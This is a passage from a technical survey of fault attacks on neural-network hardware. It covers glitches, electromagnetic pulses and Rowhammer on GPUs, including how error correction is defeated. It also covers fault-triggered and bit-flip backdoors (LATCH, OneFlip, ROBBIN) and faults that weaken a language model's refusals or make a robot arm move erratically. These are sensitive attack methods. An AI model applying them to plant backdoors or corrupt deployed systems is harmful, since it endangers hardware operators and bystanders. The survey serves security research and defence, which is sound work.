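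A fault early in the network can have the same effect as one in the softmax. Gaine and colleagues simulated an instruction skip in the first layer of a network built with CMSIS-NN, ARM's neural-network library for microcontrollers. The faulted network put 98 of 100 pictures in the first class. They did not test this fault on a chip.

### Clock glitches on FPGA accelerators

An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, with circuits that carry out many of a network's multiplications at once. Researchers often build their own on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip. Such a design may have no instructions to skip, but a clock glitch can still make its registers store results too early.

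Hommes and colleagues list three groups that have used this method. In 2020, W. Liu, Chang, Zhang and Lou (not the Liu who led the 2025 survey) disturbed the multiply-and-add units during the convolutional layers. The faults corrupted the sums in a way the attackers could not control, and the network misclassified its input. In 2024, Ordonez and Yang had enough control to steer predictions towards several different classes. Their accelerator computed the neurons of its last layers in a fixed order, so the timing of the glitch determined which neurons it affected.

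*Precision Strike* (Malik, Aydin and Aysu, 2025) attacked the last step of classification. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so a device that only needs the winning class can leave it out and use argmax, which goes through the scores and keeps the highest so far. A glitch during one of the comparisons makes the circuit skip that class. If the scores are 1, 2 and 3, skipping the third class makes the second one win.

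Malik and colleagues report that one glitch made the accelerator misclassify the chosen class in 80% to 87% of attempts without affecting the other classes. They also report that accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%. That drop presumably covers only images of the class under attack, because misclassifying one digit out of ten would lower overall accuracy by only about ten percentage points.

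Malik and colleagues call their attack targeted, but Hommes and colleagues object that the attacker chooses which class is misclassified and not the wrong answer, which is the class the model ranks second. In all three experiments, the attackers knew the circuit design and could alter the clock inside the chip, whereas a buyer of a finished accelerator normally doesn't know the design and can't alter the internal clock.

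### Voltage glitches in different layers

Voltage glitches do not require access to the clock. Etim and Szefer used them to find out which layers are most sensitive in two networks designed for quantum computers, whose raw measurements contain many errors. The first network turns the measurements of five quantum bits into one of 32 possible results, and the second decides which errors to correct. Both ran on a Cortex-M4, because such networks run on ordinary electronics next to the quantum hardware.

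In the first network, glitches in early layers caused more wrong results than glitches in later ones. The second network followed this pattern less closely. A single glitch in either its first convolutional layer or its output layer could lower its accuracy from 100% to 21.57%. That was the worst result found by an automated search for effective glitch settings, so an average glitch would lower accuracy less.

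The errors also followed a pattern. Some glitches made the second network choose the same correction whatever the measurements were, much like the softmax fault. Etim and Szefer call this a limited form of control over the output, and leave forcing an answer of the attacker's choice to later work. Real quantum computers may use FPGAs for this task, and they expect wide early layers to be fragile there too, but have not tested it.

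### The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2

The Neural Compute Stick 2 is a commercial USB accelerator. Intel has not published the chip's layout, and no documented interface exposes its internal state. An attacker can know the whole network without knowing where or when the chip computes a given layer.

In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2025), Bhasin, Jap and colleagues loaded a small digit classifier onto the stick and covered the whole inference with bursts of electromagnetic pulses. They needed about 10 million injections to find settings that worked, and most of the faults along the way were crashes or failures to load the network. After this search, they repeated a successful attack 100 times. The stick misclassified the digit in 21 attempts and reported a system error in 32, and nothing useful happened in the other 47.

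The researchers traced the misclassifications to two kinds of fault. One changed a few values in the first dense layer (where every neuron receives all the activations of the previous layer) from about −2 to more than 2,000, which gave a single class a probability of exactly 1 after softmax. The other changed many activations in an earlier layer by about 1 on average. In one such case, the correct digit's probability fell from 98% to 24%, and another digit ranked highest at 34%. Other faults changed around 300 values in the first layer by tiny amounts, and the later layers evened these out.

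*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, from May 2026, describes a larger set of experiments with three image classifiers and single pulses. After about 16,000 exploratory trials, the researchers settled on one position and one pulse strength that caused many errors and relatively few crashes. They applied one pulse per trial, either one second after the stick had started on a series of 512 photographs or one second before, and ran 256 trials for each combination:

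| Network and time of the pulse | No effect | Accuracy changed by 1 to 50 points | Accuracy collapsed | Stick failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, during | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50, during | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11, during | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18, before | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50, before | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11, before | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

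After a collapse, the stick kept returning results as usual, but the network was right less than 5% of the time until someone reloaded it. After a failure, the researchers had to switch the stick off and on again.

Most of the serious faults were therefore persistent. A pulse that arrives before the inference cannot disturb a calculation in progress, so it must have changed something the stick had stored. This could be the weights, the program or the settings for the calculation, and the experiments cannot establish which. Only some of the small changes were transient, and in those cases the stick classified the same photograph correctly at the next attempt. The faults behind the very large values Bhasin and colleagues found may have been persistent too, since many of the collapses in 2026 also pushed the outputs to the limits of the stick's number format.

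An attacker has little control over these errors. The researchers recorded 22 collapses in full. In 12 of them, the stick gave every photograph the same label, but the label differed from one collapse to the next even though the pulses were identical. In the other 10, the stick still gave about 350 different labels, compared with about 640 normally.

The pulse could be timed only to within milliseconds, which is too coarse to target a particular layer. All the results come from a single stick. The researchers did not run an equally long series without pulses to rule out other causes, although two series on different days gave almost identical results.

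### LATCH: a fault as the trigger of a backdoor

None of these attacks lets the attacker choose an arbitrary wrong answer reliably. Hommes and colleagues get round this problem by preparing the network in advance. Their attack, called LATCH, has three steps:

1. On a board with the same chip as the victim's, the attacker looks for a fault that repeatedly changes one activation to a known value. In most of the experiments this was 127, the highest possible value.
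2. The attacker trains the network to give a chosen answer whenever that activation has that value. In a tenth of the training examples, the attacker overwrites the activation and changes the label to the chosen class.
3. Once the victim is using the network, the attacker causes the fault. The network gives the chosen answer, whatever the input.

The second step also works without any training data. The attacker can edit a finished network by hand, setting a chain of weights to their maximum so that a value of 127 at the right place raises the score of the chosen class. With no fault injected, the edited digit classifier was 97.4% accurate, and the trained version was 99.4% accurate.

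The attack depends on faults that produce the same value each time. Hommes and colleagues stopped the processor after a pulse to inspect its registers, and found that the faults were not always instruction skips. When they disturbed the loading of a pixel, the register contained 0, whereas a skipped instruction would have left the previous pixel there. In another test, they put instructions that do nothing between the loading and storing of a pixel, and the pulse changed the pixel to 191. This is half of the binary code for the do-nothing instruction, so the pulse had apparently turned part of the program into data. The 127 in the second convolutional layer does fit a skip, because an emulator produced the same number when it left out the same multiply-and-add instruction.

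The researchers tested LATCH on Cortex-M4 microcontrollers with electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches. The table shows how often one attempt produced the intended value:

| Disturbed step | Pictures | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one pixel of the input | Digits | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| First convolutional layer | Digits | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Second convolutional layer | Digits | 17.8% | 100% |
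| One instruction in the second layer | Digits | 13.0% | – |
| Second convolutional layer | Photographs | 5.8% | 100% |

Whenever the value appeared, the network gave the chosen answer. The paper's 100% attack success rate counts only these cases, so the rates in the table better show how likely a single attempt is to succeed. With the 13% fault, half of the first successes came within about six attempts. Crashes count as failed attempts, and the paper does not list them separately. The set-up made the voltage glitches somewhat easier, because the board was made for such experiments and its chip ran at less than a quarter of the speed of the chip used for the pulses.

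The idea of triggering a backdoor with a fault is a few years older than LATCH. *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection on Image Sensor*, which Ritsumeikan University lists as a March 2022 paper, used an electrical signal on the camera's data line to put a mark in the picture. Someone who inspected the pictures reaching the network could have found that trigger, whereas LATCH leaves the picture unmarked when used in a convolutional layer.

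Most methods for finding backdoors look for a trigger in the input. Hommes and colleagues tried four well-known ones. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the picture that sends every picture to the same class. STRIP lays other pictures over the input and becomes suspicious if the answer stays the same. Activation Clustering looks for an unusual group among the activations of a class, and ABS stimulates individual neurons to see whether one of them dictates the answer. The deeper the trigger lay in the network, the fewer of these methods found it:

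| Location of the trigger | Digit classifier | Photograph classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel of the input | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| First convolutional layer | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Second convolutional layer | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Only Activation Clustering found the trigger in the second layer of the digit classifier. The researchers then adapted STRIP to cause the fault during the test. This version detected the backdoor almost perfectly, but it also rejected nearly all harmless inputs, which makes it useless as a filter on a working device. It might still help in testing a network before installation, since a single wrong activation did not affect the accuracy of networks without the backdoor. But the tester would have to know which activation to change and to what value, or try a great many possibilities.

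LATCH assumes a powerful attacker, who must have supplied the network or altered it before the victim installed it, and must later get close enough to the device to cause the fault. Someone in that position could plant an ordinary backdoor with much less effort and trigger it through the input, for example with a sticker on a road sign. The fault is worth the extra work mainly if the victim tests the network for backdoors or screens its inputs.

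## Faults caused by software: Rowhammer and shared power supplies

A program can cause faults without any equipment near the chip. It runs only permitted instructions and reads only its own data, but in a pattern that drains charge from nearby memory cells or lowers the supply voltage. These are still physical faults because an electrical disturbance, not a software bug, corrupts the bit. The attacker has to get a program running on the device, and usually has less control over which bit is corrupted than an attacker who uses equipment near the chip.

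### From leaking charge to a flipped bit

The main memory of computers and graphics cards is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory regularly refreshes every row of cells, reading each bit and writing it back at full strength. In GDDR6, a type of DRAM made for graphics cards, this happens at least every 32 milliseconds.

To read data, the memory activates a whole row, copying it into a buffer. Each activation makes charge leak slightly faster from cells in neighbouring rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates rows so often that a neighbouring cell loses too much charge before its next refresh. The memory then reads the wrong value and writes it back, so the error remains until a program overwrites it.

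Newer memory tends to be easier to disturb, because its cells are smaller and closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites thresholds of about 139,000 activations for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type of memory. Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, a circuit that looks for frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at once, so attackers overload it by also activating many decoy rows.

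Small manufacturing differences determine which memory cells Rowhammer can flip and in which direction, whereas an attacker with a laser can choose the cell. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports 22,918 weak cells on two test machines. About half flipped from 0 to 1 and the rest from 1 to 0, and the same cells remained weak after a restart.

The attacker therefore has to get the victim's data placed in weak memory cells. The attacker's program first hammers its own memory to map these cells, then frees that memory when the operating system will reuse it for the victim's data. Once the target bit lies on a suitable cell, the program hammers the same rows again to flip it.

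### Bit flips on graphics cards

Large neural networks mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which usually have their own memory. *GPUHammer* describes the first Rowhammer attack on such a GPU, Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation model that cloud companies also rent out. Hammering its memory was difficult because programs cannot see where their data physically lie, and the memory takes about four times as long to respond as a CPU's. Lin and colleagues worked out the layout from differences in access time, and used many threads at once to activate rows about five times as fast as a single thread could.

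Rowhammer caused only eight bit flips in the four memory banks tested, each of which has thousands of rows, but these were enough to damage another user's neural networks on the same card. A single flip in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers by between 56% and 80%.

Three more attacks followed in 2026. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards and found that nearly all their A6000s were vulnerable. Hammering the rows on both sides of the target caused an average of 129 flips per bank. They first had to find out which rows are neighbours, because the rows aren't arranged in numerical order.

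These attacks also changed the target from weights to page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations and so limit what memory it can access. If a bit flip makes an entry in one of the attacker's page tables point to another of those tables, the attacker can rewrite the second table and reach any location in the GPU's memory. Hu and colleagues also gained access to all the host computer's memory. Their attack and GeForge, another of the three, required the IOMMU to be off. The IOMMU restricts which parts of main memory a device can access.

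*GPUBreach* (2026) describes the third attack, which works even with the IOMMU on. Control of the GPU's memory is worse for a neural network than a few bit flips because the attacker can change any weight directly, not only those stored in weak cells. The attacker can also lower a network's accuracy without changing its weights. In a post quoted in Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*, the researchers report reducing a network's accuracy from 80% to 0% by changing one branch in Nvidia's mathematics library in GPU memory.

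All these attacks activated the rows next to the target about as often as the decoys. In August 2026, the Toronto group behind GPUHammer published a more intense method. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, activated the neighbouring rows much more often than the decoys. This is harder on a GPU than on a CPU, because a GPU tends to merge repeated requests for the same row into one activation. They compare the number of flips with error correction switched off:

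| Attack | Card | Flips per bank | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2.0 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 94.8 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 72,768 |

The paper's headline figure, up to 23,500 times more flips than earlier attacks, compares an A5000 with an A6000. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor produced about 7,200 times as many flips as GPUHammer and 150 times as many as GDDRHammer, although the table lists fewer flips per bank for GDDRHammer than the average of 129 in GDDRHammer's own abstract. The increase cut the time needed to find a usable flip and take over the host computer on the A6000 from nearly 22 hours with GPUHammer's method to about a minute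 with GPUThor's.

### Why error correction can make an error worse

Nvidia's main advice against these attacks has been to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. Workstation cards use a type called SECDED (single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting).

A small version has seven numbered bits, some of which are check bits. When the memory reads them, it calculates a number that is 0 if all seven are correct. If one bit is wrong, the number is that bit's position, and if several are wrong, it is the XOR of their positions. An eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even, so the memory can also detect whether an odd or an even number of bits has flipped.

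| Wrong bits | Calculated number | Odd or even number of flips | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Even | Returns the data |
| 5 | 5 | Odd | Flips bit 5 back |
| 3 and 5 | 3 ⊕ 5 = 6 | Even | Reports an error it cannot repair |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 1 ⊕ 3 ⊕ 5 = 7 | Odd | Flips bit 7, so four bits are now wrong |

Three flips look exactly like one, so the memory "corrects" a bit that was right and reports a successful repair.

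Nvidia doesn't publish the details of its error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they saw that each 16 bytes of data have one check byte, which is eight bits. A full SECDED code, which corrects every single-bit error and detects every double-bit error, needs nine check bits for 16 bytes, eight to number the positions and one for parity. Either some double errors escape detection or the layout is slightly different from the one they infer.

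With ECC off, the researchers looked for flips close enough together to defeat it. In four banks on each of the four cards, they found 387 cases of two flips in the same 16 bytes and two cases of three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the pairs and both triples. These counts suggest that ECC would fail on all four cards, but the researchers could test that only on the A6000, because the other three were rented from a provider that didn't let customers switch ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* therefore wrongly reports that the attack took over host computers with ECC enabled on all four.

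On the A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused 94 errors that the memory detected but could not repair, and one that it silently miscorrected. The detected errors occurred about once an hour. Each one stops every program on the card until someone resets the card, which is enough to disrupt a shared service.

A detected error can also help an attacker take control, because programs on the card keep running for about 10 milliseconds and can use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues found that 26 of the 94 errors could be used to change a page table. They took over the host computer with one of these errors when the IOMMU was off, and with the silent error when it was on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and getting control of the GPU's memory then took less than two minutes.

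ECC therefore blocks most simple attacks on weights. It corrects single-bit flips like those GPUHammer used, and undetected errors were extremely rare even under GPUThor's heavy hammering. But it does not stop an attacker from using a few multi-bit errors to gain control of the memory and then rewriting the weights.

ECC is also often off. Hu and colleagues explain that it is off by default on cards with GDDR6 because it takes up memory and slows the card down. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off.

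### Which cards are known to be vulnerable

All five attacks flipped bits in GDDR6. The processors used to train and run the largest models, such as Nvidia's H100, instead have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with memory chips stacked beside the processor.

| Memory | Nvidia cards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Thousands of flips per bank |
| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40, RTX Ada workstation cards, RTX 3080 Mobile | No flips with GPUThor |
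| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No flips with GPUThor |
| HBM2 | A30 | No flips with GPUThor |
| HBM3 and GDDR7 | Newer cards | Left to future work by Lin and colleagues |

The A10, L4, L40 and A30 are data-centre cards. Lin and colleagues hammered one gigabyte of memory on each card without causing bit flips, and don't know whether these cards are immune or need a different attack pattern. The A10 and the RTX 3080 Mobile even belong to the same generation as the vulnerable cards. HBM can also be vulnerable. Lin and colleagues' GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations. HBM3 and GDDR7 have extra error correction inside the memory chips, but researchers have already overcome similar protection in DDR5.

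Nvidia confirmed the problem on the A6000 in 2025. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the company recommended ECC for workstation and data-centre products from several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell. *GPUBreach* takes this as a sign that those generations may be vulnerable, but a precautionary recommendation is weak evidence of that. According to The Next Web, Nvidia issued another security notice on 21 August 2026, a few days before the GPUThor paper appeared.

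### Planting a backdoor with one bit flip

Rowhammer can also install a backdoor in a network that is already in use. A pattern in the input triggers the backdoor later, whereas in LATCH the fault itself was the trigger.

Li and colleagues call their method OneFlip because it changes only one bit in a network with 32-bit floating-point weights. Flipping a weight's top exponent bit would make the weight enormous and ruin the network, so they flip a lower exponent bit. For example, changing the exponent from 01111110 to 01111111 turns a weight of 0.75 into 1.5.

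The weight they choose is in the last layer and connects a neuron to the class the attacker wants. They then calculate a faint pattern that strongly activates this neuron when someone adds it to a picture. If the pattern raises the neuron's output from 0.1 to 10, the connection contributes this much to the score of the chosen class:

| | Original weight, 0.75 | Changed weight, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
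| Ordinary picture | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Picture with the trigger | 7.5 | 15 |

The neuron also feeds the other classes, but through smaller weights, so the chosen class gets the highest score. The change is too small to matter on ordinary pictures.

Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on four image classifiers, including one that recognises traffic signs. On average, the classifiers assigned 99.6% of pictures with the trigger to the chosen class, and their accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 0.06%. As in the bit-flip attack, the attacker needs the network's exact weights and some ordinary pictures (1,024 in these tests). *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports a similar method for quantised networks that succeeds 98.9% of the time. One flip seldom ruins a quantised network, but it can be enough for a backdoor because the attacker can design the trigger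 to amplify a small change.

### Designing the backdoor around the memory chip

To flip a suitable bit in the network, the attacker must place it on a suitable memory cell. Operating systems place data in pages of 4 kilobytes, and a bit keeps its position within its page wherever the page is stored, so the cell must be at that same position. A page has 32,768 bits, but the two machines used for OneFlip together had only 11,660 cells that flip from 0 to 1. A particular bit may therefore have no matching cell, but the attacker can usually choose from many weights.

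Hammering also flips other weak cells in the same rows. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated OneFlip on three DDR4 memory modules from different manufacturers and counted all the resulting flips. In VGG-16, the trigger worked in 70% to 86% of cases, but the unwanted flips reduced accuracy on normal pictures from 93% to 75%, 53% and 67% on the three modules. The attack is therefore much less stealthy than the original results suggest.

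The comparison somewhat disadvantages OneFlip, however. Roy and colleagues hammered long enough to make the flips repeatable and used the same flips for every method. An attacker who needs only one bit might hammer more gently and cause fewer unwanted flips. Roy and colleagues also kept the trigger's size and position the same, whereas OneFlip normally calculates its own.

Their alternative, ROBBIN, starts from the flips that a particular memory module produces:

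1. The attacker maps the weak cells in the module.
2. For each page of weights, the attacker estimates which memory pages would strengthen the backdoor most, given all the flips they produce.
3. The attacker tests the 20 most promising memory pages on a copy of the network, and keeps the best one that leaves normal accuracy above a set limit.
4. The attacker repeats this with further pages of weights until the backdoor works well enough, then places the weights on the chosen memory pages and hammers them.

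ROBBIN achieved a success rate close to 90% on all three modules with two networks, each tested in 32-bit floating point and 8-bit integers. Accuracy on normal pictures stayed above 83%, compared with 90% to 94% before the attack. An 8-bit ResNet-20 needed 70 to 86 flips, far more than OneFlip's single target bit, but all were planned.

The flips account for only part of the success rate. The trigger, a 10-by-10-pixel square, covers about a tenth of each small image. When Roy and colleagues kept the weights of ResNet-20 off the weak pages, the trigger alone produced the chosen class 62% of the time in the 8-bit version and 49% in the floating-point version. On that module, the flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%.

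*BridgeHammer* (2026) also builds the backdoor from whichever bits can be flipped in a particular chip, in a computer whose CPU and built-in graphics unit share memory. In all these attacks, the attacker has to run programs on the victim's computer long enough to map its memory, which is most realistic on a server that runs the same network for weeks. The copy of the network on disk remains intact, so an inspector who reloads it removes the backdoor and finds nothing wrong.

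### Voltage faults without a probe

Processors let software change their voltage and clock speed to save power. In 2017, Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo's CLKSCREW attack used these controls to run a phone's processor too fast for its voltage. The attack extracted an AES key from the phone's protected area and made that area accept unauthorised code. Two years later, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues presented Plundervolt, which lowered the voltage of Intel processors to recover RSA and AES keys from protected programs. Intel responded with an update that could lock the voltage control.

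Both attacks required administrator rights, but the protected areas are meant to withstand even an administrator.

On an FPGA, an attacker may be able to lower the voltage without access to any voltage control. If two customers each use part of the same chip, their circuits are separate but draw power through the same wiring. Xu, Meschkov and colleagues (2026), in *PWNN*, give the voltage drop as:

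V_drop = I × R + L × di/dt

Here I is the steady current, R is the resistance of the wiring, L is its inductance, and di/dt is how quickly the current changes. When a circuit switches many gates at once, the last term becomes large and the voltage dips. This dip affects logic elsewhere on the chip in the same way as an ordinary voltage glitch.

The simplest power-wasting circuit is an array of ring oscillators, loops of logic that switch back and forth as fast as they can. Cloud providers check customers' designs for such loops. Xu and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, got past the chip maker's design check by using a neural network as the power-wasting circuit. Their network stores its values as single bits and behaves normally with ordinary inputs, but specially chosen inputs make a large part of it switch at the same time. A check of the circuit's structure cannot find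 the attack because it depends on the input data.

In this experiment, the neural network caused errors in an AES circuit on the same chip, on two AMD development boards. Under some conditions, the attacker needed less than a second to collect the pairs of correct and faulty ciphertexts for differential fault analysis. The researchers also caused errors in a 256-bit adder. Neural network accelerators consist largely of adders and multipliers, so they are probably vulnerable to the same kind of voltage drop.

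## Faults in language models and robot controllers

Most of the networks tested so far classify images. In a preprint from November 2026, Horvath and colleagues describe what they believe are the first physical fault attacks on a language model's refusals and on a robot controller. They applied electromagnetic pulses to two Nvidia Jetson boards, the Orin Nano and the larger AGX Thor. Each board has a CPU and a GPU on one chip and stores the network's weights in separate memory chips beside it.

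### One wrong bit, sixteen wrong bytes

The boards encrypt the data they write to memory and decrypt them when they read them back. Nvidia's *Memory Encryption* explains that this protects against hardware snooping, and that it is on by default. The method, AES-XTS, works on blocks of 16 bytes:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the original data, C is the ciphertext in memory, E is AES encryption with a secret key, and T is a value that depends on the memory address. To read the block, the board reverses the calculation with AES decryption, D:

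P = D(C ⊕ T) ⊕ T

If a pulse changes one bit of the ciphertext C, decryption returns 16 bytes that look random, regardless of which bit changed or in which direction. An attacker who flips or sets bits in memory therefore replaces blocks of weights with random-looking values.

AES-XTS does not detect changes to the ciphertext, so someone who alters it can randomise the decrypted data. *SEVurity* (2020) lists this as a known weakness. Detecting the change requires a message authentication code (MAC), a check value calculated from the data and a secret key. *TME-Box* (2024) describes Intel's optional MAC protection. The processor keeps a MAC for every 64 bytes and returns a fixed pattern or raises an error if the MAC doesn't match.

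The gap extends beyond Nvidia, since *SecDDR* (2022) calls AES-XTS the industry standard for memory encryption. It was also known by 2016, when *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* demonstrated a fault attack on encrypted memory without integrity protection and recommended adding that protection despite the overhead. That attack was complicated, largely because encryption keeps the attacker from controlling the faulty value. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a neural network needs less control, because a random value may do enough damage.

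### Random weights and scale factors

A 16-byte block holds 16 weights in an 8-bit format or eight in a 16-bit format. Integers limit the damage here too, but random floating-point numbers can be enormous or invalid. In the usual 16-bit format, one bit pattern in 32 stands for infinity or NaN, so about 22% of random blocks contain at least one.

Many language models use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, as many as a 32-bit floating-point number. Nearly one in five bfloat16 patterns represents a number beyond ±10²⁴, so about four in five random blocks contain such a number.

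Quantised weights avoid this only if their scale factor is intact. With a scale factor of 0.004, the stored integers 5 and −100 represent 0.02 and −0.4. If the scale factor becomes 10²⁰, the same integers represent 5 × 10²⁰ and −10²². Depending on the format, a scale factor may apply to a few dozen weights, a row or a whole matrix. If it applies to a whole matrix, a few wrong bytes can corrupt millions of weights whose stored integers are correct.

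Some programs calculate the scale factor while loading the model, by dividing the largest weight by the largest integer, which is 127 for 8-bit weights. If a fault turns one weight into 10²⁰ before this calculation, the scale factor becomes about 8 × 10¹⁷, and every ordinary weight in the matrix rounds to zero. Horvath and colleagues measured scale factors above 10²² after faults on the Thor, compared with correct values below 0.001.

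### How normalisation contains or spreads an overflow

Language models regularly rescale their activations to keep them in a convenient range. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) gives the formula for RMSNorm, a common method, as

yᵢ = gᵢ × xᵢ / √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

where each gᵢ is a learned constant. If these constants are 1, the activations 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, because the square root is 5.

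Suppose a fault changes the 4 to 10³⁰. Its square, 10⁶⁰, is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so it becomes infinity. Dividing by infinity then makes both activations 0. A smaller error, such as 10¹⁰, doesn't overflow, but it still reduces the correct activation to almost nothing. A NaN turns all the results into NaN.

The effect of an overflow depends on where the model normalises. A language model keeps a list of activations for each token, and each layer adds its results to them. Some models normalise a layer's results before adding them. In these models, normalisation turns an overflow into zero, so the faulty part contributes nothing and the rest of the model keeps running.

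Other models normalise only what goes into a layer. The enormous number then enters the list, and the next normalisation sets the layer's whole input to zero, including the correct contributions of earlier layers. The number stays in the list, so the same happens in every later layer.

Horvath and colleagues saw this difference on the Thor. In a model of the first kind, 70% of the faults that corrupted weights removed the contribution of just one matrix, while in a model of the second kind, every such fault damaged the whole model. *ReaLM* (2025) injected errors systematically and also found that normalisation is a particular weak point of language models. Containing an overflow has a security drawback, though, because users have little reason to suspect a fault when the model keeps writing fluent text.

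In two language models of about one billion parameters each, Horvath and colleagues found that faults can weaken refusal.

### A robot arm under electromagnetic pulses

The robot in their other experiments used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. *SmolVLA* (2025) presents this model, which is open and meant for affordable robots. It has 450 million parameters. A vision encoder processes the pictures, a small language model combines them with the instruction and the current position of the joints, and an "action expert" produces the planned movements.

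A plan consists of 50 successive positions for an arm with six joints, counting the gripper. The action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them in ten steps:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.1vₜ

Here x is the draft plan and v is the correction the network calculates. The controller moves the robot through 30 positions a second and requests a new plan every 19 positions, or about every 0.6 seconds. The task was to pick up a red cube and put it in a transparent box.

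After each pulse, the researchers recalculated the plan without a fault, using the same pictures, joint positions and random numbers. They took the largest difference at any joint in any of the 50 positions and sorted the plans into five classes:

| Class | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detected | The plan contains NaN |
| Silent | The plan differs by at least 10°, but stays within the joints' limits and never jumps by more than 10° between positions |
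| Erratic | The plan differs by at least 10° and breaks one of those limits |
| Small | The plan differs by less than 10° |
| Unchanged | The plan is the same |

The robot's software normally stops when it finds a NaN. The researchers changed it to discard the plan and continue with the previous one.

They also simulated the faults by replacing one 16-byte block of weights with random bytes in each inference, 4,000 times for each part of the network. The table compares the results:

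| Part of the network | Method | Detected | Silent | Small | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Simulation | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Vision encoder | Pulses | 18% | 7% | 11% | 0% |
| Language model | Simulation | 23% | 32% | 43% | 3% |
| Language model | Pulses | 16% | 4% | 14% | 0.3% |
| Action expert, one step | Simulation | 42% | 0.2% | 54% | 4% |
| Action expert, last steps | Pulses | 25% | 0% | 12% | 11% |

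The rates are not directly comparable because every simulated fault corrupts a block, while more than half of the pulses left the plan unchanged. In both cases, however, silent faults came from the vision encoder and the language model and almost never from the action expert. A fault in one of the expert's early steps usually fades as later steps correct the plan, unless it produces a NaN. The erratic plans caused by pulses in the last steps were jagged but differed from the correct plan by only 10° to 21°.

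Pulses produced NaN more often than the simulation predicted. In the language model, 52% to 66% of the changed plans contained a NaN, compared with the 19% to 36% predicted for a single random block. Horvath and colleagues conclude that a pulse often corrupts several blocks. The observed range is close to the 53% to 64% chance that three or four random blocks would contain an infinity or NaN.

Violent movements were rare. Plans that differed by 100° or more made up at most 0.7% of the changed plans. The most extreme differed by 119° to 359° and moved several joints at once over most of their range. The arm carried out these movements in less than a second, and in one case hit the end stop of its shoulder joint. The next correct plans brought it back within about two seconds, without damage.

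A video shows the arm rearing up and lunging towards a hand reaching into the box. The measurements give no evidence that a fault aimed the arm at anyone, although the paper's abstract says the arm twice "attempted to pinch" one of the researchers. A sudden movement in a random direction can still injure someone working beside the robot.

### Faults that last until a restart

A pulse during an inference corrupts only one plan, but a pulse while the robot is loading its weights can corrupt every plan until someone restarts the robot. This is because the software does not check the weights again once they are in memory.

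The researchers applied a pulse during 163 loads of the action expert's weights. Seventeen percent of the loads were corrupt, with between one and six random blocks each. Of these, 59% produced NaN and 33% produced erratic plans. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Result | Loads |
|---|---|
| No corruption | 134 |
| Crash | 2 |
| NaN in at least one test plan | 16 |
| Erratic plans, but no NaN | 9 |
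| Changes of less than 6° | 2 |

The erratic plans differed from the correct ones by 106° to 192°, much more than when the pulse came during the expert's last steps. The expert reads the same wrong weights in all ten steps, so the later steps repeat the error instead of correcting it. In one load, eight weights that had been smaller than 0.05 became numbers such as −24,768 and −977. The simulation had predicted similar proportions, with NaN in 47% of cases and erratic plans in 35%.

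The researchers then ran the arm with some of the erratic versions. Every plan in these runs contained a jump of more than 10°, and 83% went beyond the joints' limits. None contained NaN, so the robot's existing check did not stop them.

About one load in 18 was dangerous (nine of 163), and after a failure the attacker has to make the robot load its weights again. A controller that rejected plans with large jumps would have caught all nine. It would have missed the silent faults caused by single pulses, but none of the faults during loading was silent.

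### Why other robot studies count more faults

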